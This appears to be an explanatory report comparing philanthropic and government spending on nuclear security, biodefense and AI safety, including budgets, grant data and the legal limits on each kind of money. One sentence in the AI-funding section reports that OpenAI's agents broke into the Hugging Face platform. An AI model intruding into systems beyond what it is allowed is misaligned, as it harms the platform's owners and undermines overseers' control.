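# Philanthropy beside government budgets in nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety

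## Public and private money in the three fields

Governments and private donors both pay for work to prevent nuclear war, catastrophic disease outbreaks and disasters involving advanced artificial intelligence, but in very different amounts. The US Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) $25.4 billion for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Coefficient Giving, a major private funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its largest AI safety grant ever is $160 million, for a new research organisation named Resolution. That grant equals a little over two days of NNSA's budget.

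Comparing philanthropic spending with government budgets is crude, because most of NNSA's budget pays for warheads, and no foundation is trying to compete with that. But donors, officials and scholars disagree about what the smaller philanthropic sum is for, mainly about who pays for what and under which rules.

### The fields, their agencies and their funders

Nuclear security covers preventing nuclear war, protecting weapons and weapons-grade material from theft, and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials for them (nonproliferation). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American warhead stockpile and runs the main US nonproliferation programs, whose work ranges from assessing foreign weapons programs and possible terrorist devices to improving security at civil nuclear sites (Department of Energy, 2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency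 (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that no state is diverting material to weapons.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York has long funded nuclear policy research, as did the MacArthur Foundation until it left the field in the early 2020s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, is unusual because it both funds others and runs its own projects. Private money in nuclear security often goes to Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states. It also goes to open-source intelligence, the analysis of weapons or technology programs from public data such as satellite images and trade records.

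Biosecurity covers preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Biodefense is narrower and covers government programs against deliberate biological attack, though it is often combined with pandemic preparedness in budget tables. Three US bodies matter most. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests for biological and other emergencies). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and helps states respond, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the underlying research.

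The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a London charity that funds health research, are the large private funders of work on infectious disease. Much of that money goes to illnesses that already kill many people, such as malaria and tuberculosis, so whether it counts as biosecurity depends on how broadly the field is defined. Coefficient Giving focuses on rarer and worse events. Its call for proposals (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gave as examples viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, has also entered the field. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the foundation's program on such risks, wants measures that work against any germ: tighter control of dangerous materials, earlier detection, protective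 equipment and cleaner indoor air.

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by behaving in ways their developers did not intend. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the science-policy group SSTI reported. In 2026 the department renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the page where its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out its mandate. The center, still better known as CAISI, makes voluntary agreements with developers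 and tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

The EU AI Office has had binding enforcement authority over the most advanced models since August 2026, while CAISI and AISI depend on companies' cooperation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving and makes its own grants, draws this contrast in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

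Coefficient Giving is the most often mentioned private funder in AI safety. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, created it, and it was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation is newer to grantmaking. Its chair, Bret Taylor, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* to spend at least $1 billion within a year on life sciences, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience". Only "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and the safety of AI models, and it also covers children's use of AI, so the full $1 billion is not comparable to a government's AI safety budget.

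### Appropriations, grants and company spending

An appropriation is a law by which the US Congress lets an agency spend a set sum in a given year. The most recent relevant one, an act of 23 January 2026, covers both NNSA and NIST, so one law set the year's money for American warheads and, through NIST, for testing AI models (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An authorization establishes a program or permits funding for it, but the money still has to come through an appropriation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if that bill passed, CAISI would still need an appropriation every year. Other countries have their own procedures, but there too a legislature approves the money and officials spend it.

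Philanthropic grants are gifts from a foundation, a charity or a rich individual, usually to a nonprofit or a university. Donors do not answer to voters and can change their priorities at any time, within charity law.

Companies' own spending is separate from both philanthropy and government funding. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of critical services defend themselves against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). It offered AI tools, training and technical help to organisations that may well become its customers. Such spending can do a great deal of good, but it is still a business decision about how to use the company's own products.

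The AI Biosecurity Lab, a British body that is to use AI to spot outbreaks early and speed up work on vaccines, is meant to combine government, company and philanthropic money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million, OpenAI and Anthropic together will contribute up to £200 million, and ministers intend philanthropic funding to follow. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that the companies' share consists of computing and model credits, access to models, and technical support, not cash. The credits are presumably valued at what a customer would pay for them, which may differ from what they cost the companies to supply. A headline total of £300 million therefore adds government cash to in-kind support that is valued differently. Stan also notes that the government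 did not say over what period it would spend its £100 million.

Some money is hard to classify as either philanthropy or corporate spending. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company rather than the OpenAI Foundation, gave grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience to AI (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). These are grants in form, but the company has a large stake in the policies under study. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it controls the company, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and its resources depend on the company's value. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their own equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 stock market listing price, as Pollard reported. Both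 the company's gift and the founders' personal gifts will lose value if the shares fall.

Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a laboratory that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Tuna and Moskovitz have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit personally, but the supply of money for scrutiny still rises and falls with the valuations of the firms under scrutiny.

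The three kinds of money also differ in how firm their figures are. An appropriation gives legal authority to spend within a stated time. A foundation's commitment may cover several years, and Redwood's latest is for more than $70 million over two years. A pledge of shares is even less firm, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

### Totals and the marginal dollar

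People often reason straight from totals. A state spends a hundred times as much as all the foundations together, so private money must be a drop in the ocean; or hardly anyone funds a problem, so each new dollar must do wonders. Neither conclusion follows. What a donor needs to know is the effect of the marginal dollar, the next dollar given, as opposed to the average of all the dollars already spent. A very large program can leave a small gap that nobody inside it has the time or permission to fill. In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a volunteer-scale sum for a group that had built a common format for recording the results of AI tests. CAISI has adopted the format, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where officials can compare results. CAISI's parent, NIST, has $1.847 billion for fiscal 2026, by the House Appropriations Committee's summary,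 and that total is no guide to whether the dashboard was worth having. (Founders Pledge is describing its own choices here, and it is hard to know whether NIST would have paid for something similar.)

Even when a problem has received little money, the next dollar may do nothing for a while because something other than money is short. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside the same organisation, says that when it hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Both texts come from a funder that is trying to recruit, so they may overstate the shortage. If they are roughly right, though, a capable person who took a grantmaking job there would add more than a donor who gave the funder another million dollars.

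Neglectedness, meaning how little is already spent on a problem, is thus only a sign of what one more dollar can do. It also depends on the comparison base, the public spending against which someone measures private money, which can be broad or narrow. A $10 million grant for nuclear security equals 0.04 percent of NNSA's whole budget. But NNSA's nonproliferation account held only about $2.4 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with $20.4 billion for weapons, by the Department of Energy's figures. The grant is ten times as large a share of the nonproliferation account, and it would be a larger share still of the part that funds the same sort of work the grantee does.

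In AI safety, whether private money looks larger or smaller than public money can depend on which public budget it is compared with. Congress directed at least $55 million of NIST's 2026 money to AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, and the grant to Resolution is nearly three times that. Some work has no obvious public budget for comparison. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to researchers at the University of Virginia to find out how well AI models' benchmark scores track what the models can do in a real biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). That grant is tiny beside the federal health budget if it is counted as biosecurity, but sizeable if it is counted as AI model testing.

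Private money may also change what others spend. Crowding out occurs when one source of money causes another to shrink, as when a legislature drops a program because a foundation has taken it up. Crowding in occurs when one source causes another to grow. Private money that replaces public money after a cut is called a backfill. It makes crowding out a greater concern because it may make the cut easier to repeat.

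### What the law allows each side to do

Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 percent tax on American private foundations' spending on lobbying or election campaigns, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe 5 percent. Lobbying includes both approaching legislators directly and urging the public to press them. The IRS, the US tax authority, makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research, and much of what foundations fund in nuclear and AI policy fits within it.

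The rule still lets a foundation give general support to a public charity that lobbies a little, as long as the foundation does not earmark the money for lobbying. The IRS counts a grant as earmarked if the two sides have agreed, in writing or orally, on a specific use. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells its funder that it tries to influence state mental health law as a minor part of its work; the funder owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying. For a grant to a single project, the IRS's *Specific project grants* also limits what a foundation can give in any year to the part of the project's budget that does not go to lobbying. If a charity plans to spend $1 million on a project about laboratory safety rules, including $200,000 on lobbying, one foundation can give up to $800,000. These limits apply to private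 foundations, not to rich individuals, who can give directly to a lobbying group but get no tax deduction for it. Wellcome, as a British charity, is subject to British law.

Federal agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and only on the purposes Congress named. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to commit money beyond an appropriation or ahead of it and, with some exceptions, to accept volunteers' services, according to *Antideficiency Act*, a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress passed the first version in 1870 because agencies had been spending their money early and then pressing legislators for more. Knowingly overspending is a crime that can bring a fine or prison, according to Department of Justice lawyers, who cite the Supreme Court. When an appropriation lapses, many government functions stop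 until Congress agrees on a new one.

The rule on what money may be spent on matters as much as the spending ceiling. An official who finds a gap partway through the year cannot simply fill it with money from a less active program. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* on the 2027 health bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee asks agencies to justify in detail any proposed shift of funds between programs.

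A donor also can't easily close the gap by giving the agency money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, officials must deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, so that agencies stay dependent on Congress. Congress can make exceptions by letting an agency accept gifts, and it created two separate charities, the CDC Foundation and the Foundation for the NIH, to raise private money for those agencies' work. Otherwise, a donor who wants to help a public program usually funds someone outside it.

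### Five views of what private money is for

Some donors, many of them close to the effective altruism movement, argue for funding the problems on which governments spend least, because they expect an extra dollar to do the most good there. Others want private donors to do what governments legally or politically cannot, such as paying for the part of a uranium removal that a government can't fund or hosting talks with experts from a hostile state. A third group favors small grants for research, pilot projects and advocacy that change how governments spend their much larger budgets. A fourth wants donors and states to pay into joint funds, so that neither bears the cost or risk alone. Opponents of all these approaches would leave the work to governments, which have the money, legal powers and duty to answer to voters that private donors lack.

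## Spending on nuclear security

### Warheads, nonproliferation and inspections

The nine states that have nuclear weapons spent about $118.8 billion on them in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before, according to *Premeditated* (2026) by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN has published an estimate every year since 2020. The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight combined. China spent $13.5 billion, the United Kingdom $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion and France $7.7 billion, while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together spent a little over $6 billion.

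Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. For the United States, ICAN added the $20 billion that Congress gave NNSA for warheads to the $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for missiles, bombers and submarines, so most of the American total is a request and not recorded spending. For Britain, ICAN started from published accounts and subtracted the cost of submarines that carry only conventional weapons. China publishes nothing reliable, so ICAN took 4 percent of an outside estimate of all Chinese military spending, a percentage based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. For North Korea, ICAN multiplied a South Korean estimate of the North's national income by two old percentages. ICAN campaigns against these weapons and has no reason to understate the total, but it leaves out the cost of cleaning up test sites and compensating victims. Even an error of $20 billion would hardly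 affect a comparison with foundations' spending.

American programs to stop nuclear weapons from spreading cost a small fraction of that. The largest is NNSA's Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account, which received $2.367 billion for fiscal 2026. The administration has requested $2.390 billion for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The account peaked at $2.581 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. For 2026, the administration had requested $2.285 billion, according to another Congressional Research Service brief, and Congress provided $82 million more.

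The 2027 request looks flat overall, but it would shift money between programs. Global Material Security, which helps other countries guard nuclear and radioactive material and catch smugglers, would fall from $525 million to $391 million. The program that removes weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from civilian sites would fall from $328 million to $266 million. Counterterrorism and emergency response would rise by 29 percent, to $686 million. Some of the decreases do not reflect less work, because NNSA is still spending the extra money that Congress gave Global Material Security for 2026 and is moving some of the uranium and plutonium work into its weapons account.

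In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed much less, $2.085 billion, 12 percent below the current year. The Congressional Research Service quotes the committee as wanting "to reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States". The House bill would increase spending on warheads, though by less than the administration requested. The Senate's appropriators had not produced a bill by mid-July.

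The Pentagon has a smaller program, Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began by securing weapons material in the former Soviet Union. Its budget is $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is $221.3 million, according to the Department of War's *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026). The Pentagon gives a single total that includes work on biological and chemical threats, so counting all of it as nuclear security overstates the nuclear part. Together, the program and NNSA's account come to $2.65 billion for 2026, about 2 percent of what the nine nuclear-armed states spent on nuclear weapons.

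International inspections cost even less. The IAEA's regular budget, to which all its member states must contribute, includes €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026 (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025), or about $193 million at the average 2025 exchange rate. Most of this pays for safeguards, which are the inspections and the monitoring that goes with them.

The IAEA's nuclear security program, which helps states protect material from theft and sabotage, gets only €7.3 million from the agency's regular budget. The agency has planned another €43.0 million of nuclear security work for 2026 that depends on extra contributions, so it can count on only about 15 percent of the money for this program. Member states also froze the whole regular budget in cash terms, rejecting a proposed 3.8 percent annual rise to cover inflation.

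Members don't always pay even their compulsory contributions. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the European Union objected that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August, a warning the EU addressed in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

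### Private grants, year by year

Private giving is harder to follow because no legislature publishes it. The main source is the Peace and Security Funding Map, an online database of grants. Candid, an American nonprofit that collects data on foundations, built it with the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. The map's totals for six years appear in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events.

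| Year | Private grants for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

On these figures, private giving fell by two thirds between 2018 and 2021. MacArthur's departure can't be the main explanation, because giving began to fall before the foundation announced it was leaving, and MacArthur kept making grants until 2023. Some of the fall may be an artifact of the data. The database grows as funders report their grants, and the bettors quoted the 2021 total only about a year later, when some grants were probably still missing. Grant databases also commonly record a multi-year grant entirely in the year of the award. If this one does, a few large awards could account for the 2018 peak.

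The compilers' rules also affect the totals. The *Peace and Security Funding Index*, an analysis by Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group that accompanies the map, sorts grants into 24 issue areas, including nuclear issues. A grant on military AI or on diplomacy with Iran might plausibly go under another heading. The index counts private foundations, public charities and community foundations, so it misses direct gifts from rich individuals. It tracks grants, so it should also leave out what NTI spends on its own projects. Unless the compilers correct for it, the index could count the same dollar twice, because some charities both receive and make grants. The Ploughshares Fund, for example, makes grants and has received them from MacArthur. Unlike the index, the map also includes US government grants, which have to be filtered out to get the private total.

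Nuclear work is a small part of peace and security philanthropy. Peace and security grants of all kinds came to a little under $400 million, or 1.2 percent of the nearly $33 billion in foundation giving that Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group examined.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) used the same database and put private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, below the $52 million average of the six yearly totals above. Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, so she knew the data well, but she was also writing to persuade donors to give more.

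### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. In 2015 it narrowed its giving to a few large programs called Big Bets, each with a time limit and a midpoint review. One of them, on nuclear weapons, aimed to halt the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025.

Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's nuclear security program at around $20 million a year from 2015, more than $100 million in all. Toma's average for 2014 to 2020, taken from the funders' database, is about $15 million a year, which is nearly a third of all the private money she counted.

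The February 2021 midpoint review found that grantees had supplied credible policy proposals and helped keep channels open between governments, but it found no path from there to the program's intermediate and long-term goals in the time allowed. Valerie Chang, who led the program, told Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had no "line of sight" to its goal. That is not surprising, since only governments can stop producing the material or give it up. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) points out that MacArthur could have publicly adjusted its objectives but chose to leave.

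Sources differ on when the foundation announced its decision. Inside Philanthropy gives late 2020, Toma gives June 2021, and Persbo and Seyle give July 2021. The mid-2021 dates fit better with an evaluation finished in February 2021.

MacArthur ended its funding gradually, setting aside $30 million for a final round of grants through 2023. The first 28 organisations shared $21.3 million of it. The largest part, $9.2 million, went to six partnerships that maintain nuclear dialogue, among them the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Other grants paid for work questioning the theory of nuclear deterrence, research on the links between nuclear and climate risks, and efforts to bring new people into the field. The final round came to about $10 million a year, so MacArthur's funding had already fallen before it left the field.

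The later loss looks modest in dollars. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to start giving about $10 million a year to nuclear work, so Toma estimated the gap after 2023 at roughly $5 million a year. But Longview's money may not go to the same organisations. Her map of who funded whom showed a group of organisations with few major backers besides MacArthur. Larger organisations could survive on other donors' money and still lose good programs. MacArthur's grants were also large, lasted several years and left grantees fairly free in how to use them, unlike small one-off grants. A major funder's departure may make the next dollar given more valuable if a capable group is about to lose its only funder.

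Toma had "very high confidence" that a massive loss of experts would follow. Three years later, Persbo and Seyle described a funding crisis and a shortage of new people and ideas, which fits her forecast. But they trace the trouble to well before MacArthur's withdrawal. They cite Mitchel Wallerstein, then a MacArthur vice president, who counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left the field in the following decade. Many organisations then turned to governments for grants, but government funding shrank too.

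### The Carnegie consortium

Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the field's largest private funder, announced a joint fund on 22 April 2025. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) puts the starting sum at up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie promised up to $4 million over two years. The other founding members were Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens (a peacebuilding organisation that also makes grants) and an anonymous donor. The members planned to open a first call for proposals later in 2025, partly on how AI and weapons in space might change nuclear risks, and to invite think tanks, university centers, independent organisations and individual researchers to apply.

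According to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, the smallest grants would probably be $500,000, which allows for about 20 grants at most. Carnegie collects the proposals and passes them to the consortium's members. Persbo and Seyle explain that each member independently judges the proposals and decides what to fund, and may get matching money for a proposal it picks. Both work for PAX sapiens, so they are describing their own employer's scheme. Matching makes a donor's money go further from that donor's point of view, but it adds money to the field only if the matching money would not otherwise have gone there.

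The fund comes to about $5 million a year over two years, between a quarter and a third of what MacArthur used to give annually. Not all of that money is new. Carnegie has awarded more than $160 million for nuclear security since 1983, an average of just under $4 million a year, not adjusted for inflation, and Longview already had a nuclear program.

### The private share, from the widest base to the narrowest

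The table compares each public budget with two private figures: $27 million for 2021, the latest year in the series, and Toma's average of $47 million. The public figures are for 2025 or 2026, so the years don't match, and the true private figure for 2026 could be outside this range.

| Public spending | Amount | $27 million is | $47 million is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, nine states | $118.8 billion | 0.02% | 0.04% |
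| US nonproliferation and threat reduction | $2.65 billion | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| NNSA's arms control and nonproliferation office | $212 million | 13% | 22% |
| IAEA nuclear verification, regular budget | $193 million | 14% | 24% |
| IAEA nuclear security, including unfunded work | $57 million | 48% | 83% |

The uncertainty about private giving makes no difference to the comparison at the top of the table. The nine states spend $47 million on their weapons in about three and a half hours, and if foundations gave twice as much, the states would spend the same amount in seven. Toma compared the $42 million a year she expected from private donors after MacArthur's exit with the US government's annual spending of $63.4 billion, and argued that the field was badly neglected. Her arithmetic is right, but much of the government money buys missiles, bombers and submarines.

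The lower rows of the table are closer to what grantees do. NNSA's arms control office provides technical support for negotiations, reviews export licences and develops ways to verify treaties, subjects that foundation-funded experts also study. Private money equals roughly an eighth to a fifth of the office's budget. However, a foundation can pay for a study of inspections but cannot send inspectors into an enrichment plant. Foundations also could not make up for late payments by IAEA members, whose €124.2 million in unpaid contributions is about three times Toma's figure for a year of private giving.

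The private share of funding is even higher for independent research on nuclear policy, but it depends on how much governments give to the same think tanks and universities. If foundations give $47 million, the private share would be 70 percent with $20 million in government funding and 32 percent with $100 million. In either case foundations would fund a large part of the work, and losing a single donor of MacArthur's size could leave a noticeable gap.

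Private donors matter most in advocacy, since governments have little reason to pay for campaigns against their own weapons programs. Toma knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that spent money on elections or lobbying, the Ploughshares Fund and the Council for a Livable World. By ICAN's count, companies with a significant part in making nuclear weapons spent $134 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, although that includes lobbying for their other business, such as Boeing's airliners.

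## Spending on biodefense

NNSA has its own budget, but no single account pays for American biodefense. The money is spread across programs in many departments, so any total depends on which programs are counted. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) lists 24 federal bodies with some role, including the Postal Service and the Smithsonian Institution. Published totals range from $835 million for fiscal 2014 to $30.3 billion just before the 2026 budget request, and much of the difference comes from definitions.

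### Which programs count

Researchers at the Center for Health Security, now part of Johns Hopkins University, published a long series of articles adding up federal money for civilian biodefense. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put the president's request for 2014 at $6.69 billion. They worked from agencies' budget documents and asked officials about anything the documents did not cover. They counted programs with significant biodefense goals and left out general disaster programs that do not mention biodefense, programs that only protect soldiers, and money only for pandemic flu.

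They then split the total into a narrow group and a mixed group. The narrow group held programs that dealt entirely with deliberate biological attacks on civilians, such as research on anthrax vaccine and BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early. The mixed group held programs that had at least one major part serving biodefense but also had other purposes, such as the grants that help hospitals prepare for a rush of patients after any disaster. The narrow group came to $835 million, or 12 percent of the total. Over the fourteen years from 2001, it came to $13.9 billion out of $78.8 billion.

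The 2014 budget request for the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and supplies for emergencies, was $510 million. The stockpile holds anthrax antibiotics, but also chemical antidotes and treatments for radiation, so Sell and Watson put it in the mixed group. Their $6.69 billion total therefore includes the full $510 million, while their $835 million total excludes it. The amount the stockpile spends on biological threats must be somewhere between zero and $510 million.

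The count similarly included pandemic flu at some times and excluded it at others. A year later the center's researchers widened the series to "health security", which included pandemic flu, emerging diseases, and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Their total for 2015 was $12.5 billion. Under the new rules, programs devoted to biodefense in 2014 came to about $1.7 billion, twice the earlier figure, partly because the researchers now included an animal disease laboratory in Kansas that they had earlier treated as mixed.

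Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated 2017 funding for these programs at $12.9 billion. About 13 percent of that, or $1.7 billion, was for countering bioterrorism, and another 20 percent was for countering radiological and nuclear threats. The widened series includes some of NNSA's nonproliferation programs, so adding its total to the nuclear spending in the previous section would count that money twice.

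The government had no total of its own until Congress ordered one. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) is a crosscut, meaning a count of one kind of spending across all departments. It shows $12.1 billion for 2022 and a request of $11.3 billion for 2023. Agencies listed every program that served the national biodefense strategy and estimated what percentage of each mixed-purpose program went to biodefense. In principle, this is better than counting a mixed program whole or not at all, but it depends on officials' guesses. If they had judged 40 percent of the 2014 stockpile request to be for biological threats, for example, $204 million of it would have counted.

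OMB's breakdown by purpose is less precise. OMB split the money for programs with several purposes equally among them, and it left $2.9 billion of the 2023 request uncategorized. The report's summary puts prevention at 6 percent of the total, but its table shows $264 million, which is 2.3 percent. OMB described the categories as dated and overlapping and promised better ones in later reports. The law requires a new analysis every year, but no later edition seems to be public.

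Estimates also differ on military spending. For 2006, Sell and Watson counted $583 million at the Department of Defense, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) lists $1,679 million. The two counts for the health department agree to within about 1 percent. Most of the military gap is probably because Sell and Watson excluded programs for soldiers.

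The largest total comes from a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), the president's 2026 request would cut $3.372 billion from $30.276 billion of existing biodefense funding. The report does not explain how the group reached the $30.276 billion, which is two and a half times OMB's figure for 2022. Nothing in the other budgets suggests growth on that scale, so the total presumably includes a good deal of general medical research or military spending. The 11 percent cut may be accurate for the group's own list of programs, but the $30 billion is hard to use for anything else. The Council on Strategic Risks' *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023) presents the parts of federal biodefense investment in charts.

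### From the anthrax letters to the 2027 request

No one has counted biodefense spending over the whole period by one method, so the table combines the available counts. The jumps between sources are mostly due to differences in how they define biodefense spending.

| Fiscal year | Total | Counted by | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 billion | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | Includes military programs |
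| 2002 | $5.0 billion | Same | First budget after the anthrax letters |
| 2005 | $9.5 billion | Same | $7.0 billion without Project BioShield |
| 2009 | $8.2 billion | Sell and Watson | $6.0 billion without Project BioShield |
| 2013 | $5.9 billion | Same | Estimate |
| 2017 | $12.9 billion | Watson and Watson | All health security threats |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | OMB | Leaves out emergency COVID-19 money |
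| 2023 | $11.3 billion | Same | Request |
| Before the 2026 request | $30.3 billion | Friedrichs | Method not stated |

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and senators, and five people died. The health department's biodefense funding rose from $324 million in fiscal 2001 to $2.98 billion in 2002, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count. Much of it came from a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill that President Bush signed on 10 January 2002. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a brief surge of spending at the state and local level, when many laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and arranged to open around the clock.

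The peaks in 2005 and 2009 are partly an effect of bookkeeping. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying medical countermeasures, and released it in three installments, in 2004, 2005 and 2009, each of which the government spent over several years. Without BioShield, Sell and Watson's totals for 2006 to 2013 stay between $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion, so inflation was slowly reducing their real value. Some programs shrank even before adjusting for inflation. The 2014 request for the CDC's support of state and local preparedness was $658 million, 30 percent below the 2002 level.

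Annual totals also leave out the largest sums, because Congress pays for big outbreaks through emergency bills. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense lists $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. The Zika money took seven months to pass, and the government covered part of the cost with money from existing biodefense programs. OMB excluded the COVID-19 emergency money of 2020 and 2021 as a one-time response. Even so, its 2022 figure is a little inflated, because the health department was still paying for the Omicron wave out of its regular budget. The Biden administration also asked for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, outside the annual appropriations. That was nearly eight times its regular request, and OMB left it out of the crosscut too.

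For 2026 and 2027, the government has published figures for single agencies but no official total. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of the health department that runs BARDA and the stockpile. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion for the agency, $355 million (about 10 percent) less than Congress provided for 2026.

### The medical countermeasures budget

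In July 2026 the health department published an estimate that developing, buying and storing medical countermeasures for civilians would cost $66.9 billion over fiscal 2025 to 2029 (ASPR, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, 2026). If funding stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, it would fall $33.5 billion short, about half of the total.

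| Agency | Need, 2025–2029 | With flat funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $37.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $27.9 billion |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $8.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| NIH | $17.1 billion | $16.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| CDC | $3.2 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Food and Drug Administration | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | none |

The $66.9 billion is a total for 2025 to 2029. It includes the $6.7 billion that Congress provided for 2025 and another $6.7 billion that the president requested for 2026. The remaining $53.5 billion is for 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap*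 (2026) wrongly describes the need as "an additional $66.9 billion" through fiscal 2031, which doubles the gap and puts the end date two years too late.

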